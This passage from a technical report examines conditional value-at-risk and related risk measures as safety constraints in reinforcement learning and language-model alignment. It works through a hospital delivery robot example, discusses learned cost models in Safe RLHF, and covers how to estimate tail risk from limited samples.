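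The 1999 paper proved the formula for distributions without ties, and the 2002 paper extended it to all distributions. Every $t$ in the formula gives an upper bound on CVaR, so a designer can show that CVaR is at most $d$ by finding one $t$ for which the expression is at most $d$. For a fixed $t$, the expression is the mean of a modified cost, so algorithms for expected-cost constraints need only modest changes to handle CVaR.

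### The tail is also an average

CVaR over the worst 10% of deliveries is slightly lower for A than for B, although only A ever injures anyone. Out of 10,000 deliveries under A, the worst 1,000 consist of one collision and 999 wall brushes, for a total cost of 1,999. Under B, the worst 1,000 have two wall brushes each, for a total of 2,000. At this $\alpha$, A meets any CVaR budget that B meets.

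The difference of 0.001 comes from the choice of round numbers, and at any $\alpha$ below 0.0999 A has the higher CVaR. But severity stands out only gradually as the tail shrinks:

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Deliveries in the tail, out of 10,000 | Collisions as a share of A's tail | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.999 | 2 |
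| 0.05 | 500 | 0.2% | 2.998 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 10.99 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% | 100.9 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 2 |

The pattern has a simple explanation. Suppose a catastrophe costs $K$ and happens with probability $p$, which is less than $\alpha$, and nothing else costs as much. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of deliveries then contains every catastrophe. Catastrophes make up a share $p/\alpha$ of this tail, and other deliveries, with a mean cost of $m$, make up the rest. So

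$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{p}{\alpha}\,K+\Big(1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)\,m.$$

For A at $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is $0.001\times1000+0.999\times1=1.999$. The collision contributes 1, ten times its contribution of 0.1 to the ordinary mean. But CVaR also multiplies the contribution of every wall brush in the tail by ten, so one collision still counts as much as 1,000 of those brushes. Suppose the hospital sets a CVaR budget of 2 at $\alpha=0.1$. If every other delivery in the tail has one wall brush, the robot can hit a person about once in 10,000 deliveries and stay within budget. If it learns never to brush a wall, it can hit a person once in 5,000. The robot can still trade fewer wall brushes for more injuries, as it could under an expected-cost budget.

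How small $\alpha$ has to be depends on the ratio of the costs. A catastrophe supplies at least half of CVaR when

$$\alpha\le p\,\Big(1+\frac{K}{m}\Big).$$

With $p=0.0001$ and a ratio of 1,000, this happens at about $\alpha=0.1$. If the cost function made a collision only ten times as bad as a brush, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.001. Even when a collision contributes a large share of the CVaR, it cannot be identified from the CVaR alone. At $\alpha=0.01$, A's CVaR is 10.99, almost the same as the CVaR of 11 for a robot that brushes a wall eleven times in one of every hundred deliveries. CVaR comes close to the cost of the collision only when $\alpha$ is close to $p$.

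CVaR estimates become very noisy when the tail fraction is small. The worst 0.01% of 10,000 deliveries, for example, is a single delivery. CVaR also stops depending on $p$ once $\alpha$ is below $p$. At $\alpha=0.00001$, CVaR is 1,000 whether the robot hits a person once in 10,000 deliveries or once in 100.

Researchers often choose much larger tail fractions. Keswani and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ in their main experiments. At that value, the tail includes every delivery in which A or B causes any harm, so the CVaR of each policy is twice its mean harm.

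### Minor harm outside the tail

Deliveries that cost less than VaR have no weight in CVaR. A robot that brushes a wall twice in every delivery has a CVaR of 2 at every $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.1, B has the same CVaR, even though the first robot brushes walls five times as often.

CVaR does limit these costs indirectly. VaR is never larger than CVaR, so if CVaR is at most $d$, no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of deliveries can cost more than $d$. Keswani and colleagues prove a tighter limit for costs whose tail has a standard smooth shape. If the excess over VaR follows an exponential distribution, the fraction of deliveries that cost more than $d$ is at most $\alpha/e$, or about 3.7% for $\alpha=0.1$. A's costs do not have such a shape because they jump from 1 to 1,000.

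This indirect limit is weak when the budget is high, and a small $\alpha$ often requires a high budget. At $\alpha=0.001$, a budget of 100 barely rules out A, whose CVaR is 100.9, but allows a robot that brushes a wall a hundred times in every delivery. A designer who lowers $\alpha$ to catch collisions will probably need another constraint for wall brushes.

A CVaR budget also allows a single delivery to have an arbitrarily high cost if such deliveries are rare enough. When costs are never negative, a cost of $K$ or more with probability $p\le\alpha$ contributes at least $pK/\alpha$ to CVaR, so a budget of $d$ implies $p\le\alpha d/K$. For $\alpha=0.1$, $d=2$ and a collision cost of $K=1000$, the limit is one collision in 5,000 deliveries.

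### A tighter budget for the mean

An expected-cost budget can give the same guarantee. For costs that are never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the worst deliveries cost at least as much on average as all deliveries do. The right-hand one holds because the total cost in the tail cannot exceed the total cost of all deliveries. Keswani and colleagues point out that CVaR reaches this upper limit when a fraction $\alpha$ of cases have the same positive cost and the rest cost nothing. More generally, it reaches the limit whenever at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases have a positive cost.

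So if the hospital wants CVaR to be at most 2 at $\alpha=0.1$, it can instead limit the mean cost to $0.1\times2=0.2$. Markov's inequality then gives the same limit on collisions as the CVaR budget did, one in 5,000 deliveries. But the mean budget is stricter about minor harm. It allows at most one wall brush in every five deliveries and rejects both A and B, while the CVaR budget allows up to two brushes in every delivery. A CVaR constraint therefore offers no better guarantee against rare severe harm than the tighter mean budget, but it lets the robot cause more minor harm in exchange for reward. This may be valuable, since a robot held to a mean budget of 0.2 might hardly leave the loading bay.

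If harm occurs in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, CVaR equals the mean harm divided by $\alpha$, so a policy meets a CVaR budget of $d$ exactly when it meets a mean budget of $\alpha d$.

Keswani and colleagues argue that a CVaR constraint gives a stronger guarantee about the tail than a constraint on the mean. Leaving aside errors in the learned cost estimates, a CVaR budget of $d$ keeps CVaR at or below $d$, whereas a mean budget of $d$ only keeps it at or below $d/\alpha$. Their argument is correct when the two budgets are equal, but a mean budget of $\alpha d$ gives the same bound as a CVaR budget of $d$. The CVaR constraint then still has the advantage of a smaller allowance for estimation error, which grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, compared with $1/\alpha$ for the mean constraint.

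The upper bound fails if costs can be negative, as with learned cost models. The ten responses in the earlier example, nine at −1 and one at +9, have a mean of 0 but a CVaR of 9 at $\alpha=0.1$. If no cost is below $-L$, the designer can add $L$ to every cost, apply the bound and subtract $L$ again:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]+L}{\alpha}-L.$$

With $L=1$, the right-hand side is exactly 9. A cost model with no known lower limit has no such bound, so a budget on its mean cost does not limit its tail. CVaR has a clearer advantage for such a model than for the robot.

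### Coherence

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and called a measure coherent if it meets them all. For costs, and with $\rho$ for the measure, the conditions are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy costs at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks: $\rho(C_1+C_2)\le\rho(C_1)+\rho(C_2)$.
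- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds that amount to the risk.

VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of a total can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together, and the same can happen on a hospital route. Suppose the robot blocks a lift in 6% of deliveries and a fire door in another 6%, at a cost of 10 each time, and never blocks both in the same delivery. At $\alpha=0.1$, the lift costs and the fire-door costs each have a VaR of 0, because each occurs in fewer than 10% of deliveries. But the robot blocks one or the other in 12% of deliveries, so the VaR of the total cost is 10.

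CVaR is subadditive in this example. It is $0.06\times10/0.1=6$ for each obstacle and 10 for the total, which is less than $6+6=12$. Because of ties at VaR, the mean of the costs at or above VaR is only 0.6 for each obstacle but 10 for the total, so it violates subadditivity, as VaR does.

If one team is responsible for lifts and another for doors, each can work to its own CVaR budget, and the CVaR of the whole route will not exceed the sum of the two budgets, even if failures tend to happen together. If the teams use VaR budgets instead, the VaR of the whole route can exceed their sum.

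Coherence is a good reason to choose CVaR over VaR, but not over the mean, which also meets all four conditions. A measure can be coherent without giving extra weight to severe harm.

### Doubt about the probabilities

CVaR can also be understood as an ordinary mean under pessimistic probabilities. Acerbi and Tasche write it as a weighted mean, with weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1 and are as large as possible on the worst cases. No other weights within these limits give a higher mean, so

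$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}[w\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1.$$

CVaR is also the highest mean cost that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of cases, if no case can become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can raise A's collision rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 and give the remaining probability of 0.999 to deliveries with one wall brush, for a mean of $0.001\times1000+0.999\times1=1.999$. For B, it can raise the probability of two brushes from 0.1 to 1, for a mean of 2.

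This gives designers a way to choose $\alpha$. Suppose they measure costs in a simulator and believe that no outcome is more than ten times as likely in the real hospital as in the simulator. Then the real mean cost cannot exceed the simulator's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. If they think the simulator could understate probabilities by up to a factor of 100, they should use $\alpha=0.01$, which gives a CVaR of 10.99 for A.

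However, the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. If B has no collisions because the simulator contains no people, its CVaR will be 2 however small $\alpha$ is. CVaR can allow for harms whose probability is underestimated, but not for harms that never appear in the data.

### Other ways to weight bad outcomes

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the designer choose the weights more freely. Writing $q(u)$ for the cost at quantile $u$, from the lowest at $u=0$ to the highest at $u=1$, it has the form

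$$\rho_\phi(C)=\int_0^1\phi(u)\,q(u)\,du,$$

where the weights $\phi(u)$ are never negative, never decrease as $u$ rises and integrate to 1. Constant weights give the mean, and weights of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ give CVaR. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, list several others, including linear weights, $\phi(u)=2u$, and power weights, $\phi(u)=(1+k)u^k$ for a chosen $k>0$. VaR is not spectral, because all its weight is on one quantile and the worse ones have none.

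For A and B, linear weights give the same results as Buchak's theory with $r(p)=p^2$, and power weights with $k=9$ give the same results as $r(p)=p^{10}$, apart from the sign, because both methods weight outcomes by rank. Spectral measures can restore some weight to minor harm outside the tail. For example, the spectral measure that adds half the mean to half of CVaR at $\alpha=0.0001$ is 500.2 for A and 1.2 for B. But the weight on a case depends only on its rank, so doubling the harm from a collision without changing its rank exactly doubles its contribution to the measure.

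Optimized certainty equivalents relax that restriction. They generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by replacing $(C-t)_+/\alpha$ with another function $g$ of the difference between the cost and the threshold:

$$\rho(C)=\inf_{t}\,\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(C-t)]\big\}.$$

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this family for both rewards and constraints. A designer can choose a $g$ that rises faster than linearly with the excess. With $g(x)=x+0.01x^2$, the measure is the mean plus one hundredth of the variance, which is 1.40 for A and 0.404 for B. This separates the two policies clearly without a tail fraction, because squaring makes a collision count for much more than 1,000 brushes. Choosing such a $g$ is similar to raising the cost of a collision, and the designer has to justify it in the same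 way.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, changes the limits on the adversary. CVaR limits the factor by which each case can become more likely to $1/\alpha$. EVaR limits only the average of the logarithm of these factors, taken over the adversary's new probabilities, to $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The adversary can therefore make a rare case far more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely if it changes the others less. An equivalent definition is

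$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{z>0}\;\frac{1}{z}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{zC}]}{\alpha}\right).$$

EVaR is coherent and is never lower than CVaR. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can raise A's collision rate from 0.0001 to about 0.318, which gives A an EVaR of about 318, while B's is still 2. EVaR therefore separates the policies at this tail fraction, where CVaR does not. However, $e^{zC}$ grows so quickly with cost that a few extreme cases can determine the result, and EVaR is infinite if very high costs do not become rare fast enough.

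First-order stochastic dominance compares whole cost distributions instead of reducing each one to a number. One policy is at least as safe as another in this sense if, for every cost level $c$, it is no more likely to exceed $c$. Its mean is then no higher, nor is its VaR or CVaR at any $\alpha$, or any other spectral measure. The designer has to rank outcomes by cost, such as a collision above a brush, but doesn't have to choose a tail fraction, weights or the ratio between those costs.

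Dominance often cannot rank two policies. B is more likely than A to cost more than 1 but less likely to cost more than 2, so neither dominates the other. A dominance constraint also needs a reference policy.

Chittepu and colleagues use this idea to train language models, with the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. Since exact dominance is hard to impose, they add up the improvements at quantiles where the new model has a lower cost than the reference, and require the total to reach a target. Quantiles where the new model is worse do not reduce the total. If the hospital applied this rule with B as the reference, A's cost would be 1 lower than B's between the 90th and 99.99th percentiles, for a total of 0.0999. A target of 0.05 would therefore accept A as a replacement for B despite A's collisions. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their total does not certify dominance.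 Their proof that the matching spectral measure falls by at least the target applies only when no quantile becomes worse, and they expect training to bring the remaining increases in cost close to zero.

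## What the tail is taken over and how severity is scored

Policy A's CVaR of 1.999 at $\alpha=0.1$ depends on four choices. Each case in the tail is a single delivery, the randomness comes from events in the corridor, a late collision counts as much as an early one, and hitting a person is scored as 1,000 times as severe as brushing a wall. Changing any of these can change which policy has the worse tail, so "the worst 10%" has no definite meaning until the designer has made all four choices.

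### Adding up a delivery or taking its worst moment

A robot wedged against a wall for 1,000 steps and one that hits a person have the same total cost, so no tail measure computed from total cost can distinguish them. The designer can instead score each delivery by its highest-cost step, which gives 1 for the wedged robot and 1,000 for the collision. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, study the CVaR of this maximum. They recommend it where the extent of a brief violation matters more than its accumulation. In their example, a stormwater system, the highest water level is a useful guide to how far a flood spreads and how fast water leaves through the outlet. Collisions with people seem to meet this condition better than wear on a wall does.

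Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a cost that adds up over steps, so they can't use a maximum directly. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) solves this by recording the highest step cost so far and counting only the amount by which each step raises it. Step costs of 0, 1, 0, 1,000 and 1 then count as 0, 1, 0, 999 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 1,000. That paper constrains the expected maximum, while Chapman and colleagues use a running maximum for CVaR. They solve the problem for each value of a threshold and then choose the best threshold. Adding the running maximum to the state makes their exact method computationally demanding, and they demonstrate it on a system with only two dimensions. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) avoids the extra state variable by computing an upper bound on the CVaR instead of its exact value.

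A maximum does not count repeated harm. Once the robot has hit one person, hitting a second does not raise the score, and neither does scraping along a wall for the rest of the delivery after brushing it once. A designer who cares about both repeated harm and the worst single harm needs separate budgets for the sum and the maximum.

### Single steps

Lee and colleagues take the tail over individual steps, pooled from all episodes. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the wedged robot and the collision get different scores. For example, if every delivery has 1,000 steps, the worst 0.1% of steps have a mean cost of 1 for a robot that is always wedged and 1,000 for one that hits a person once per delivery.

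For policies A and B, however, fewer than one step in 1,000 has any cost, so CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1 is just ten times the mean cost per step, or 0.004 for both policies. In the navigation tasks of Lee and colleagues, where each step is either safe or unsafe, CVaR is likewise a fixed multiple of the mean whenever the share of unsafe steps is below $\alpha$. Pooling steps also discards which delivery each step came from, so a thousand brushes in one delivery count the same as one brush in each of a thousand deliveries.

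Chapman and colleagues contrast their limit on the CVaR of the whole trajectory with methods that limit the CVaR at each time step. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone at each of 1,000 steps. At $\alpha=0.01$, the CVaR at any one step is 10. But about 9.5% of deliveries include a collision, so the CVaR of the delivery's maximum cost is 1,000.

### Prompts and responses

A language model's response depends on the prompt, which comes from a user or a test set, and on the model's random sampling of words. Expected harm is the same whether a developer averages over responses or prompts first, but a tail measure such as CVaR can change with the order.

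Suppose model M gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts every time and never to the others, while model N gives a harmful response to every prompt 1% of the time. A harmful response costs 1 and any other costs 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, three reasonable calculations give three different comparisons:

| What the developer computes | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over all responses to all prompts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
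| Mean cost for each prompt, then CVaR over prompts | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| CVaR over responses for each prompt, then the mean over prompts | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The second calculation detects a model that reliably fails on certain prompts, which an attacker can look for and reuse, while the third detects a model that can fail for anyone who asks often enough. Pooling all the responses hides the difference between these two kinds of failure.

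The strictest option would be to limit the cost of every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) relaxes this to a limit on the mean cost, as Dai and colleagues did. Harmless responses can then offset harmful ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". A tail constraint is stricter than a limit on the mean and looser than a limit on every response, but its strictness also depends on the prompts. If a developer doubles the share of hostile prompts in the test set, the tail gets worse even though the model hasn't changed.

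### A whole deployment

A hospital chain might care about the total cost of all its deliveries rather than the cost of any single one. Suppose its robots make a million deliveries under policy A, each independent of the others. The mean total is 400,000. A single delivery has a standard deviation of about 10, and for independent deliveries the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number, so the total has a standard deviation of about $10\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10{,}000$. The total is roughly normally distributed. The worst 10% of a normal distribution has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean, so

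$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}\approx 400{,}000+1.755\times 10{,}007\approx 417{,}600.$$

This is only 4% above the mean, although the robots will hit about 100 people. For the chain, these collisions are a nearly certain expense, so a measure of bad luck barely reflects them. For B, the same calculation gives about 401,200.

The tail separates A from B much better for a deployment of intermediate size:

| Deliveries added together | CVaR of A at $\alpha=0.1$ | CVaR of B at $\alpha=0.1$ |
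|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 1,000 | about 1,300 | about 440 |
| 1,000,000 | about 417,600 | about 401,200 |

With 1,000 deliveries, the chance of at least one collision is about 9.5%, so nearly all of the worst 10% of such deployments include one. A collision is very unlikely in a single delivery and almost certain in a million. Changing only the reporting period from a delivery to a month, with $\alpha=0.1$ fixed, can therefore turn a constraint that favors A into one that clearly rules it out.

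These totals assume independent deliveries, but robots that run the same software are likely to fail together. Suppose one software update in 100 leaves the whole fleet with a faulty sensor. With the fault, robots hit a person in one delivery out of 100, and without it they never do. A random delivery still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, so its CVaR is still 1.999 and the mean total for a million deliveries is still 400,000. But a fleet with the fault hits about 10,000 people, at a total cost of about 10.3 million. The CVaR of the total rises to about 1.3 million at $\alpha=0.1$. At $\alpha=0.01$, it is about 10.3 million, compared with about 427,000 for independent deliveries. A tail constraint on single deliveries misses this danger at any $\alpha$, because it depends only on the distribution of cost for one delivery and not on whether deliveries fail together.

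### Chance and ignorance

The faulty sensor could also represent the designer's uncertainty. Suppose there is only one version of the software, and the designer thinks it has a 1% chance of containing the fault. The mean cost per delivery is then either 10.3 or 0.3, and the CVaR over these two possibilities at $\alpha=0.1$ is $0.1\times10.3+0.9\times0.3=1.3$. This equals the 1.3 million from the last example divided by a million deliveries. Over a long deployment, random variation between deliveries averages out, but uncertainty about the shared fault does not.

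In a paper, a promise of safety with high confidence may refer to either kind of uncertainty. In their 2025 safety test, Chittepu and colleagues set the upper bound at the sample's mean cost plus a margin proportional to the sample's standard deviation divided by the square root of its size. If the hospital tested A this way on 10,000 deliveries and one had a collision, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.56. With a million deliveries and 100 collisions, it would fall to about 0.42. More data brings the bound closer to the mean of 0.4, but A's CVaR stays at 1.999. The test therefore guards against uncertainty about the mean but does not limit how unevenly the harm is distributed.

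Even when a paper measures only chance, the randomness may be artificial. Lee and colleagues used a simulator in which the same actions always led to the same results, so they added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5% of the action's range. This noise creates the tail that their policies control. In a hospital, such noise would represent small errors in the robot's movements but not a patient stepping out of a doorway.

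### Early and late harm

Discounting changes which deliveries belong to the tail. With $\gamma=0.99$, seven wall brushes in the first seven steps add about 6.8 to a delivery's discounted total, while a collision at step 500 adds about 6.6, so the delivery with the brushes ranks as worse.

A tail over steps treats late harm differently from a tail over discounted totals. Lee and colleagues show that it is equivalent to stopping each episode at a random time, with early times more likely, and taking the CVaR of the cost at that moment. Discounting then makes a late collision less likely to be sampled but does not reduce its cost. If the robot always hits someone at step 500 and causes no other harm, the chance of stopping at that step is $0.01\times0.99^{500}$, or about 0.000066. The CVaR over steps is 6.6 at $\alpha=0.01$, about 660 at $\alpha=0.0001$, and the collision's full cost of 1,000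 once $\alpha$ is below 0.000066. The CVaR of the discounted total is 6.6 for every $\alpha$. The tail over steps is therefore better for rare late harms, but only at tail fractions far smaller than those commonly used.

### The cost scale

VaR requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Gilbert (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as a reason to use quantiles when people give feedback in words such as "good" and "bad". If a designer replaces every cost $c$ with $f(c)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, the VaR changes from $v$ to $f(v)$, so the order of policies by VaR stays the same.

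CVaR has no such protection, because it averages the costs in the tail and so depends on the distances between them. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a conversion that removes these distances by replacing each numerical reward with its position in the order. Applied to the robot's costs, it gives 0 for no harm, 1 for one brush, 2 for two brushes and 3 for a collision. At $\alpha=0.01$ the results are

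| Scale | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs (collision = 1,000) | 1 | 2 | 10.99 | 2 |
| Ranks (collision = 3) | 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 2 |

Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, but A has the worse CVaR on the original scale and B does on the rank scale. This comparison reverses when a collision is scored as 101 times as severe as a brush. VaR gives the same comparison on both scales, but at this tail fraction collisions don't affect it.

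CVaR is positively homogeneous and translation invariant, so the designer can safely multiply all the costs by a positive constant or add a constant to them, as long as the budget changes to match. Other transformations, such as taking logarithms to stop large costs from destabilising training, can change which policy looks more dangerous.

### How a cost model learns its scores

The robot's designer at least chose the 1,000 to 1 ratio deliberately. In the Safe RLHF method of Dai and colleagues, a neural network learns the cost scale from two kinds of human judgement. Crowdworkers first label a response as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which is more harmful. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ is trained to minimise

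$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes the score of the more harmful response above the other. The remaining terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret a label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

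The comparison term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that people judge one response more harmful than another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The difference therefore reflects how consistently people agree on which response is worse, not how much worse it is. If 99% of annotators judge one response worse than another, the best-fitting difference is 4.6, whether they are comparing two insults or an insult and a working recipe for a bomb.

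The labels have the same limitation. Suppose 99.9% of annotators would call a slur harmful. From the labels alone, its best-fitting score is $\ln(0.999/0.001)$, or about 6.9. A response that recommends a lethal dose of a medicine might look harmless to a third of the annotators, and its score would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. Comparing the two responses directly could correct this, but annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, and these two would rarely share one.

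Without labels, the comparisons do not fix a zero point either, because adding 5 to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every difference unchanged. In their 2025 method, Chittepu and colleagues drop the label terms, which they think artificially inflate and deflate the costs. Their data then give no direct reason to treat zero as the boundary of harm, or a score of 2 on one prompt as worse than a score of 1 on another. The scores can only gain these meanings from how the network generalises between prompts. This is a serious problem for a tail taken over all prompts, because finding that tail requires comparing scores across prompts.

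### Confidence or damage?

The scores probably still carry some information about severity, because large differences in harm are usually easier to see than small ones. Dai and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the comparisons add something to the labels. Training improved harmlessness much less when they used the raw output of a harmful-or-harmless classifier as the cost than when they used their cost model. However, this does not show that a response with twice the score does twice the damage.

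The judgements are also noisy. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the human label for 85.83% of test responses but the human ranking for only 70.44% of pairs. It is therefore better at classifying responses as harmful or not than at ranking them by how harmful they are, and CVaR relies on the ranking.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can even outweigh the labels. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so a harmless response might get a positive cost because it is less safe than the other four. Their argument seems to count each label once, but the loss above includes both labels in every comparison, so each label counts four times. If all scores start at zero, the least safe of five harmless responses gets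 four upward pushes from its comparisons and four equal downward pushes from its label. As the other scores fall, the upward pushes weaken and its score drops below zero.

Their evidence that the Safe RLHF cost model seems to react to keywords is more worrying. When a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith, the model scores the response 0.80, on the harmful side. If many scores are like this, the worst 10% of responses will include harmless ones that happen to contain alarming words. Pandit and colleagues replace the score with a classifier's probability that a response is unsafe. This score has a clear meaning, but because a probability can't exceed 1, an obvious minor harm and an obvious catastrophe both score close to 1.

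Converting scores to probabilities preserves the order of individual responses, but it can still reverse a CVaR ranking. Suppose the worst 10% of model X's responses all score 2, while in model Y's worst 10% half score 6 and half score −1. Y has the higher CVaR, 2.5 compared with 2. After conversion with $\sigma$, X has the higher CVaR, 0.88 compared with 0.63. Both calculations use the same responses and the same network scores.

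For learned scores like these, VaR has a clearer meaning than CVaR. A VaR of at most zero means that the cost model classifies no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of responses as harmful, which depends only on the boundary the labels supply. A CVaR of at most zero implies this too, but beyond that, a difference between two CVaRs reflects average confidence as much as harm.

To learn how much worse one response is than another, a developer has to ask people for amounts, not only for rankings. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can reliably find the model people most prefer from comparisons between responses alone, because comparisons do not reveal whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. They therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses. A similar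 method might work for severity, though what an annotator would pay to avoid a dangerous response may have little to do with the harm it does to others.

Another option is to define the severity scale by the harm that results. *MME-Safety*, a benchmark by Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), assigns scores of 1 to 3 to minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 to irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 to lethal or catastrophic outcomes. But if a developer used these scores directly as costs, a catastrophe would count at most ten times as much as the mildest harm.

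## Estimating a tail when severe events are rare

The CVaRs of policies A and B so far came from known probabilities, but a hospital has only a record of past deliveries. The simplest way to estimate CVaR from $n$ recorded costs $C_1,\dots,C_n$ is the plug-in estimator, which treats the record as if it were the whole distribution:

$$\hat c_\alpha=\hat v+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-\hat v)_+.$$

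Here $\hat v$ is the VaR of the recorded costs. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the estimate is the mean of the worst $\alpha n$ costs.

Suppose the hospital runs each policy for 100 deliveries and averages the worst ten, so $\alpha=0.1$. The chance that A hits nobody is $0.9999^{100}$, or 99%. If so, its ten worst deliveries almost certainly each involve one wall brush, and the estimate is 1.0. B's estimate depends on how many deliveries have two brushes, and averages 1.88. A therefore looks much safer than B, although the true values are 1.999 for A and 2 for B.

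The mistake is worse at $\alpha=0.01$, where A's true CVaR is 10.99 and B's is 2. If the hospital runs 1,000 deliveries and again averages the worst ten, B's estimate is 2 in practically every sample, but in 90% of samples A's estimate is only 1.

A's estimate is correct on average. In about 1% of samples of 100 deliveries, a collision raises the estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ to $(1000+9)/10=100.9$, which brings the mean over all possible samples to 1.999. But the hospital sees only one sample, so its estimate will usually be about half the true value and occasionally about fifty times the true value. A single delivery can also reverse the comparison with B. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this instability is unavoidable when costs are heavy-tailed, even if the best option is clearly better than the others.

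### How many episodes a tail needs

Published error bounds are easy to misread because the meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) and *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) use it for the confidence level, such as 0.95, while Mulumudi and colleagues use it for the tail fraction, as in this report.

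The estimators also differ. Kolla and colleagues use the formula above, while Prashanth and colleagues add up every cost at or above $\hat v$ and divide by $\alpha n$. The two agree closely when costs vary continuously, as both papers assume. A's costs don't vary continuously, and in a typical sample of 100 deliveries, 30 cost exactly 1. The second formula adds up all 30 and divides by 10, which gives 3.0, although the mean of the ten worst costs is 1.0.

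If no delivery can cost more than $K$, a simple bound holds even with ties. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the gap between the recorded and true probabilities of exceeding any given cost. Adding up that gap over all costs from 0 to $K$ and dividing by $\alpha$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat c_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha|\le\frac{K}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

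For A, with $K=1000$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 deliveries, the margin is 136, while the CVaR is about 2. The margin is very cautious, because the estimate's standard deviation is about 1, but even that is half of the CVaR. In large samples, the standard deviation for bounded costs is at most about $K/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, since no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of deliveries exceed VaR. The number of deliveries needed for a given accuracy then grows as $1/\alpha$.

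Costs with no fixed maximum may still be light-tailed, which means that extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast. For these, Prashanth and colleagues show that the probability of an error larger than a small $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$6\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c\,n\,\varepsilon^2\alpha^2}{2(s^2+v^2)}\Big),$$

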